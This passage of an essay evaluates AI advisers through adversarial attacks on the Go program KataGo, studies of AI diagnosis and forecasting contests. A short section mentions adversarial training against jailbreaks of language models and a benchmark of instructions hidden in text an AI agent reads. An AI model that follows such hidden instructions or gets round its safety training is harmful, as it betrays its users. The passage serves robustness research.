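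In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, however, it could run a frozen copy of KataGo's network on any position, and it used the output to predict KataGo's replies.

The first version of the attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that computer programs use. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

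When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a very different attacker. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring at once. For most of the game KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances is above 99 per cent, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. The new attacker also beat the unpatched program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
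|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Extra search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so it is not a practical defence.

The attacker plays badly by normal standards. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes the test as imperfect because the attacker was predicting his moves as if he were KataGo.

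Rating systems cannot represent this pattern because they give each player a single number. In the Elo system, a player rated Δ points above an opponent should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of their games. The attacker won 97 of 100 games against KataGo, but if KataGo is 1,000 points above the novice and the novice is 400 above the attacker, the attacker should win only about one game in 3,000.

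The attacker won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, though even this is remarkable for a program that loses to novices. People applied the method far more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

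Professionals and amateurs had practised with KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness. The positions that expose it rarely come up in games between people, so experts had tested KataGo thoroughly in the positions they tend to reach but hardly at all in these.

### Retraining

Self-play can leave a Go program with exploitable weaknesses, even though the program always faces an opponent as strong as itself. An idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go gives an opponent nothing to exploit, but real self-play stops far short of that. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) suggests that a program may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes if its only opponent chooses moves exactly as it does.

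In December 2022 Wu's project began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of KataGo's training games, initially 0.08 per cent. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against one later network at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two other defences on newer networks. In one, they alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and the attacker to beat the latest KataGo, over nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a *vision transformer*, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type relied too much on local detail. They trained new attackers against each defence. The table also includes a result from the project's website, *Adversarial policies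 in Go*, for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
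| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, same separate attacker | ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents it from recapturing. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to handle one could still fail against another.

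The defences helped somewhat. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from the 81 per cent quoted in news reports to 4 per cent when the program searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Even so, every defence lost to some new attacker, often one trained with a small fraction of the computation used to train the program.

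The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Volunteers have kept training the program since, so current versions may be harder to beat. Finding weaknesses may also take less work now. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train an attacker before searching for situations in which a game-playing system fails.

### Superhuman on average, or never superhuman?

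Adam Gleave, who led the research, told Scientific American that his team had started saying "typically superhuman" (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*). Wu called the strongest programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". A forum post about the attack had a stronger claim as its title, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. On that view, KataGo was only ever superhuman against ordinary opponents.

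There is a good argument for the harder reading, since the attackers break no rules and Go has no separate category for wins by trickery. The claim that no human can beat KataGo was false even before anyone knew it. But "ordinary opponents" is an odd name for a group that included the best players in the world. Even after the attack, KataGo is still far better than all of them at the game as they play it, and that is a real ability.

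A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how large that advantage still is. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one, starting each game with two extra stones. The extra stones were worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. He won the second game by 4.5 points.

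Shin won the third game by 11.5 points after starting about 18.5 points ahead, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo gained points in both of the games it lost. Those gains somewhat overstate the difference in skill, since a player who is ahead will give up points for safety, and Shin had planned to avoid fights. Three games is also a very small sample. Still, the result is consistent with KataGo being stronger than the best human in normal play, but by a smaller margin than many had assumed. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already done so from a far worse starting position.

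Wu's description fits the evidence better than the forum post's title, but both parts of it need qualifying. An average depends on the mix of opponents, just as the ranking of the AI system and the engineer at the reservoir depended on the share of flood weeks. In Go, the program's weaknesses may also change the mix. If there is prize money, publishing the attack will raise the share of opponents who know it.

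Ring positions are rare in ordinary games, but an opponent who wants one can produce it in nearly every game. A worst-case failure that would occur by chance once in ten thousand games may therefore occur in most games against someone who is looking for it.

Comparing KataGo's worst case with a human's is also hard. Humans may have weaknesses that millions of practice games would reveal, but nobody can play that many against an unchanging copy of a professional, and a real professional who lost twice to the same trick would start watching for it. Tseng and colleagues use a narrower standard called *human robustness*, which requires that a program not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. KataGo clearly fails this standard, because amateurs easily learn to see the danger to the ring.

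### Opponents who study the adviser

A Go professional could have KataGo review her games against other people, or let it play strangers online for money. Her own games will seldom contain the positions where it fails, so its long record is a good guide to the quality of its reviews. That record is little help in predicting how much money the same program would make online, because the strangers can adapt to it by looking up the attack.

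Many advisers work in environments of the second kind. Fraudsters probe the systems that banks use to detect them, and traders look for predictable patterns in one another's orders. People also try to make language models ignore their safety training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a defending model and an attacking model against each other, much like the arms race in Go. The training cut the success rate of one automated attack method from 45 to 7 per cent and of another from 49 to 10 per cent, but a third still succeeded 25 per cent of the time, down from 62. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the text an AI agent reads, repeats its search for attacks against each defence because a real attacker "always moves last".

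In such settings, an overseer learns little from a high score on a fixed set of attacks. KataGo's retrained networks did very well against the old attacker and then lost to its successor. A better test is to give someone time, access and a reason to make the adviser fail, and to repeat this after every repair. Keeping the adviser's workings secret offers limited protection, since people used a method discovered on KataGo to beat FineArt, whose code is not public. The rule against early passing was a stronger repair than retraining. It stopped the first attack completely because it removed the losing move, while retraining only made the losing moves less likely.

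An attacker's 97 per cent win rate does not show how often an AI adviser will fail in difficult cases. The ring attacker was built only to make KataGo lose, and it needed a frozen target that it could query at will and about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor. No opponent steers hospital scans or river conditions towards an adviser's weaknesses, but rare weaknesses can still matter there because a change in conditions may make a rare situation common.

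The reservoir manager can still start with her AI system's record on past floods when judging how it handles storms, since storms will not adapt to it, but the company that runs the new dam upstream might. Suppose the company earns more by releasing water when electricity prices are high, and notices that her system always makes room for the inflow it announces. It could announce large releases early, let her empty her reservoir at the town's expense, and then release the water whenever it liked. Ten years of accurate forecasts would not have tested the system against this, because nobody upstream had anything to gain from studying it then.

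## Medical diagnosis: simulated cases, lay users and clinics

A diagnostic system's environment can change even though patients do not search for its weaknesses as Go players did with KataGo. The patients in a hospital may differ from those in the study where the system did well, and so may the people who describe the symptoms to it. Results from simulated cases, members of the public and working clinics therefore support different conclusions about AI diagnosis. A much older rule for chest pain shows that a medical decision sometimes needs few facts.

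### Three questions about chest pain

Doctors at a hospital in rural Michigan used to send about 90 per cent of patients with severe chest pain to the coronary care unit, which became overcrowded. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, gave the doctors a chart of probabilities from a regression model. Their decisions improved and stayed better after Green and Mehr took the chart away. The doctors seemed to have learned which facts mattered, without needing the model's exact weights.

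Green and Mehr turned those facts into a *fast-and-frugal tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions in which every question offers a way to stop:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, a part of the heartbeat's trace? If yes, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If no, give the patient a regular bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any one of a few other warning signs, such as an earlier heart attack? If yes, choose the coronary care unit, and if no, a regular bed.

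The tree caught more of the heart attacks than the doctors had, with fewer false alarms, and outperformed the regression model. But the evidence is thin, because the comparison covered a small number of patients at the hospital where Green and Mehr developed the tree. The tree also does not use the far more sensitive blood tests for heart damage that hospitals now have.

The best tree depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a missed heart attack is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary place in the unit. Then the unit should take a patient whose probability of a heart attack is *p* whenever *kp* > 1 − *p*, or

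*p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

If *k* is 19, the threshold is 5 per cent. If the unit is nearly full, an unnecessary admission may displace someone sicker, which could lower *k* to 4 and raise the threshold to 20 per cent. A hospital with few beds might therefore need a tree that sends fewer people to the unit.

A hospital today could use a tree like this, updated to include a blood test, as a baseline for AI advice on admissions. It would not work as a baseline for naming diseases, which is what most studies of AI diagnosis measure.

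### Hard cases and a simulated patient

MAI-DxO is a Microsoft system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. *Science* published the main study of it on 22 October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version in detail.

The benchmark uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks difficult, instructive cases. Each simulation opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI system then asks questions or orders tests before committing to a single diagnosis.

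A language model with the full case file, called the *gatekeeper*, supplies the answers. It reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a result consistent with the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

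A second language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the diagnosis has the main disease right but lacks a detail that would not change treatment much. When in-house physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the model's verdict on five and considered it too strict in four of those.

MAI-DxO has one language model play five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the output for errors.

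In the published study, MAI-DxO named the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36 per cent right with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. In the earlier version, physicians had no references because the original cases are online and they might have found the answers by searching.

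The earlier version also reports that the 21 physicians were all generalists, with a median of 12 years of experience. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A hospital might work on such a patient for days. More time would probably have helped the physicians, but it seems unlikely to have closed the 47-point gap.

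Specialists might narrow the gap further. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that generalists would refer many of these patients, and ask whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team. The right comparison depends on who would otherwise make the diagnosis. The study's comparison is roughly right for a remote clinic with one generalist, but a teaching hospital would need to know how MAI-DxO compares with its specialists, which the study did not test.

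### Counting the cost

The researchers priced each case so that nobody could win by ordering every test. They charged $300 per visit, with consecutive questions counting as a single visit, and took test prices from the 2023 list of a large US health system. These are the results of Nori and colleagues from 2025, when MAI-DxO ran on OpenAI's o3 model:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
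|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians' figures cover only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. The difference in cases did not favour the AI systems, because they tended to do better on the recent ones.

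The orchestration therefore made much more difference to cost than to accuracy, since o3 alone was already far more accurate than the physicians. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO asked early whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

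These sums allow a fair comparison of advisers in the simulation, but a hospital can't expect to save the same amounts. They leave out the time patients spend waiting for results and the risk of injury from invasive tests, including cheap biopsies.

### Does the lead hold on ordinary cases?

MAI-DxO also outscored physicians on a second set of more typical emergency cases, with 80 per cent to their 47 per cent, EconoTimes reports. Microsoft used this set to test whether MAI-DxO's advantage came from rare diseases, which a generalist may never have seen.

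This is strong evidence against the idea that the lead depends on the choice of hard cases. If *h* is the share of hard cases in a mixture of the two sets, the AI system's lead in percentage points is

47*h* + 33(1 − *h*) = 33 + 14*h*.

MAI-DxO's lead is at least 33 points for every mixture. In the invented reservoir example, enough floods could reverse the ranking because the engineer was better in flood weeks. Here, the ranking could reverse only if there were some other kind of patient whom physicians diagnosed better. If physicians were 10 points better on such patients, those patients would have to make up more than 77 per cent of the total to outweigh MAI-DxO's 33-point lead on the emergency cases.

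A language model also outperformed physicians in another emergency-care comparison, but by a smaller margin. Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses* quotes a report in *Science* that the model gave the correct or a very close diagnosis in about 67 per cent of early emergency-room cases, compared with roughly 50 to 55 per cent for physicians.

None of the 304 hard cases involved a patient who was well or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds disease where there is none. The emergency cases probably do not fill this gap. *SDBench* describes them as similar in form to discharge summaries, which hospitals write for patients they have admitted. Many people who come to an emergency department go home the same day, and cases of this form would probably leave them out.

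False alarms could matter a lot among those people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have a serious disease. A system that detects 80 per cent of them finds 40. If it also gives a serious diagnosis to 10 per cent of the other 950, it adds 95 false alarms, and about 70 per cent of its serious diagnoses are wrong. Physicians raise false alarms too, and nothing in the study suggests that they would do better, because it did not measure false alarms in this group.

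The format also doesn't score the *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Doctors need this list early on to rule out the dangerous conditions first. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the language models Rao and colleagues tested were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at producing the list. MAI-DxO keeps such a list internally, so it may do better, but its score reflects only the final answer.

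The next study should include some of the missing patients. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that researchers will test MAI-DxO on triage in the emergency waiting rooms of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The emergency cases in the benchmark came from records at the same hospital. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of about 425,000 emergency stays there between 2011 and 2019. A good result would show that the system's skill carries over from written records to live patients, but not how well it would carry over to a hospital with different patients and equipment.

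For now, a hospital could reasonably use MAI-DxO as a second opinion on seriously ill patients whose diagnosis is unclear, particularly where no specialist is available. The results do not justify letting it decide who can safely go home.

### When patients describe their own symptoms

The gatekeeper answers accurately and in clinical language. A frightened person at home may leave out the most important symptom, and someone who has drunk hand sanitiser may deny it.

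Bean and colleagues (2025) tested language models with members of the public in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a study later published in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web search. Everyone had to say what level of care was needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms.

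| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

The models' knowledge did not always reach participants' answers, for two reasons. Participants often gave incomplete descriptions, so the models mentioned a relevant condition less often than when they had the full scenario. When a model did mention one, it often listed other conditions too, and many participants left the relevant one out of their answer. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model told one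 to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results poorly predicted how people would do with each model. This is a reason to be cautious about any diagnostic test in which software plays the patient, including Microsoft's.

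All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. A better model could help by asking for missing symptoms, as MAI-DxO does, and by giving one clear recommendation. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well people would do with the best current chatbots, but much better evidence that a model's score on written cases can be a poor predictor of how well the public will do with it.

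Newer products can also give poor advice. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health service 60 scenarios written by clinicians, varying details such as the patient's race and access to care. The service recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but 52 per cent of its responses to emergencies recommended too little urgency. The researchers entered the scenarios themselves, so these errors did not come from lay users misunderstanding the service. Like the earlier models, it seems to have judged urgency less reliably than its medical knowledge would suggest.

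A hospital that wants to put a chatbot on its website should therefore test it with people who resemble its patients, and compare their results with those of people using a search engine. It should also score whether participants seek the right care, because someone who goes to hospital in time does not need to know the name of the disease.

### AI advice in working clinics

In clinics, the system usually advises a professional rather than the patient. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by the company Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant that it had found a possibly serious problem. The clinicians still made every decision.

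Independent physicians then reviewed the records of a random sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and about one treatment error in every 14.

The benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. At first, 35–40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red warning. After managers encouraged clinicians to use the tool and tracked how they responded, the share fell to about 20 per cent. A clinic that installed the same software without this effort might benefit much less.

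There is less evidence that patients got better. Among those whom Penda contacted afterwards, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most illnesses in primary care pass anyway, so even a useful tool may have little visible effect on recovery. The reviewers worked from written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can reduce apparent errors without changing the care. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, also took part in the study.

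Better advice does not always improve doctors' decisions. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. Flawed advice can also do harm. Bihorac's *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians given some deliberately wrong suggestions scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those given only accurate ones.

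Some of the best evidence on patients comes from breast screening with a specialised image-reading system rather than a language model. The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. The AI system scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In results published in 2025, radiologists in the AI group detected 29 per cent more cancers and did 44 per cent fewer readings.

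Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Lång's team therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next screening. Many of these are aggressive cancers that screening missed. The rate, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (ratio 0.88, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure, and it may have been better. It did not measure whether fewer women died.

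A screening programme that resembles Sweden's has good reason to adopt this system. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so a clinic there could not expect to cut its readings by 44 per cent. It might still find more cancers, but the trial compared AI support with two radiologists, so the clinic would need a trial against its own standard practice to know how much the system would help.

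## Contests of judgment: forecasting and choosing experiments

Forecasting contests measure judgment more directly than medical studies do. Each question is about a future event whose outcome is known within weeks or months, so no grader has to decide whether an answer was close enough, as graders must with a diagnosis. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that a model cannot have memorised the outcomes, which is also true of live trading.

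### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually answer with a probability *p*. The *Brier score* compares it with the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule: forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance. If she reports 70 per cent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90 per cent, it worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50 per cent.

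A forecasting score means little unless the reader knows the questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) notes that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He concludes that we can only rank forecasters against one another. That ranking still depends on which questions the organisers choose.

### Professionals against bots

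In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest for people and bots on the website Metaculus. No AI had won it before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Metaculus releases a new batch of topical questions each week of the Cup (Metaculus, 2026). The order near the top can change quickly. On 20 August, a bot was first but people were second and third, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, who works with one of the competing AI companies.

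Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a more controlled comparison in which ten professional forecasters with excellent records face the ten best bots. It scores the two teams with

100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the humans gave to it. If the bots say 60 per cent and the humans 50, the bots gain 18 points if the event happens and lose 22 if it does not.

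| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest gap between the professionals and the bots is far too small to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). It is equivalent to the professionals giving a probability of 50.13 per cent to what happened and the bots giving 50 per cent. A year earlier, with the bots again at 50 per cent, the professionals' figure would have been 61 per cent. The bots have made a large and real gain on some of the best human forecasters in the world.

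In spring, both teams received the same 99 questions. Metaculus's examples include how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March. All the questions resolved within about five months. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days, so they may have seen slightly more recent news.

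The bots averaged −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numeric questions. If those averages held, the bots would win any contest of yes-or-no and numeric questions in which more than 42 per cent were numeric. In the actual contest, 27 per cent were numeric. Metaculus warns that these samples are small, so the 42 per cent is only an illustration.

The result also depended on how success was measured. The professionals had the better forecast on 64 per cent of the spring questions. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, the professionals would have done that well less than 1 per cent of the time. The average score was still close because many of the bots' wins were larger. There was no clear winner by the official score, but someone who needed the better forecast as often as possible would have preferred the professionals.

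An organisation that uses a single bot should also expect a weaker result than the team's. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Combining forecasts probably helped the bots more than the professionals, since the professionals had already seen one another's answers. But adding weaker bots lowered the team's score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

### ForecastBench and the market price

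The other main contest, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the rest from databases of information such as share prices or economic statistics.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, it had extrapolated that this would happen in November. AI systems caught up first on the database questions, where looking up many past values helps. By July, a system from the company Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, though the difference in their overall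 accuracy was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.41).

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price, which is the crowd's estimate of the probability, from ten days before their forecasts are due. This offers an obvious simple rule: submit that price unchanged. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what the rule would score. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), so that 100 is perfect and always saying 50 per cent gives 50. These are the figures for market questions in August 2026:

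| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Most of the test models would have been more accurate if they had copied the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for running so many tests. Without that correction, Cassi and the superforecasters were both significantly more accurate. Dominus defends reading these two results uncorrected because other people had singled both out beforehand. This defense is convincing for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark, but less so for Cassi, because the Institute had singled it out for ranking high on what must have been largely the same questions.

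A rule based on how often events happen is much weaker. In the spring FutureEval tournament, 33 per cent of the yes-or-no questions resolved as yes. Someone who knew this in advance and answered 33 per cent every time would have averaged a Brier score of 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. Assuming that little will change is still a useful starting point, and Metaculus instructs its own bots, in their standard prompt, to put extra weight on the status quo.

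The superforecasters' score has problems of its own. They answered once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. To compensate, ForecastBench measures each forecast against the market's accuracy on the same question. The superforecasters' average Brier score on market questions was 0.0173 lower than the market's. ForecastBench subtracts this from the market's average over all questions, which was 0.0769 in August:

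0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596, and 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6.

In April the same forecasts had an index of 80.3. The forecasts had not changed, but newer questions were harder for the market and raised its average. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* called the comparison extrapolated rather than head-to-head. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound. The Institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026.

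Good Judgment also doubts that systems whose forecasts stay close to the market price can tell when the market is wrong. In *Not So Fast*, it discusses a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions. The superforecasters hardly moved their forecasts after news that contained no signal from the central bank, and they turned out to be right. One set of rate decisions is little evidence about AI forecasting in general. Still, anyone asking about a local matter that no market covers should give more weight to results that systems achieved without a crowd's forecast.

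### From predicting events to advising on decisions

The reservoir manager usually needs a conditional forecast, which tells her how likely a flood is if she opens the gates and how likely it is if she keeps them shut. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts told him that the systems had probably improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters.

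Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead her. Suppose engineers on her river have mostly opened the gates when heavy rain was coming. Floods will then have followed open gates more often than shut ones, even though opening the gates reduces flooding. A system that forecasts well from those records could advise her to keep the gates shut when opening them would be safer. The Institute is studying causal forecasts using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and observe what follows. Within the game, this gives them the ground truth that the manager lacks.

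Skill also varies by topic. According to Alexander, both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year at only 5 per cent. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest a shared mistake, but a single surprise proves little, since events given a 5 per cent chance should happen about one time in twenty.

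### From months to years

Questions that resolve within months leave long-range judgment largely untested. Suppose one forecaster expects a town's demand for water to grow by 1 per cent a year and another expects 3 per cent. After three months their forecasts differ by half a per cent, which a warm week could hide. After twenty years, one predicts growth of 22 per cent and the other 81 per cent. The town needs to know which forecaster is right before it builds a second reservoir, but a contest lasting one season could not show this.

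Feedback on long-term questions is also too slow to build a track record. A bot can collect 300 scores in a season, but its first score on a twenty-year question would arrive in 2046, long after its owners had replaced the model. Kahneman and Klein's condition of quick feedback is therefore not met for machines or people. Testing a current model on old questions doesn't solve the problem, because its training data probably includes the outcomes. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), Sempere similarly argues that excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

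Some evidence extends beyond a few months. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, with horizons from hours to years. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. Matching event rates is a modest achievement, because forecasts can do it without separating likely events from unlikely ones. Answering 33 per cent to every yes-or-no question in the spring tournament would have matched them exactly.

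Forecasters can also break a distant question into nearer ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with *conditional trees*, which it built from interviews with 24 people, mostly about risks from advanced AI. The aim is to find early events that would change a long-range forecast. For instance, an engineer might give a dam a 10 per cent chance of failing by 2050. She might raise this to 28 per cent if inspectors find cracks next year, which she thinks has a 10 per cent chance, and lower it to 8 per cent if they do not:

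0.1 × 28 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.

Next year's inspection will test her forecast about the cracks, but not whether cracks should raise the risk to 28 per cent. She still has to rely on what engineers know about dams to judge that.

A good short-range record is still some evidence of long-range skill, because forecasting at either range takes careful research and sensible use of past frequencies. This evidence is strongest where the same process continues over the whole period and weakest where the answer depends on slow trends or unprecedented changes. Checking a system's forecasts for contradictions can also reveal some errors before the outcomes are known.

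### Choosing experiments

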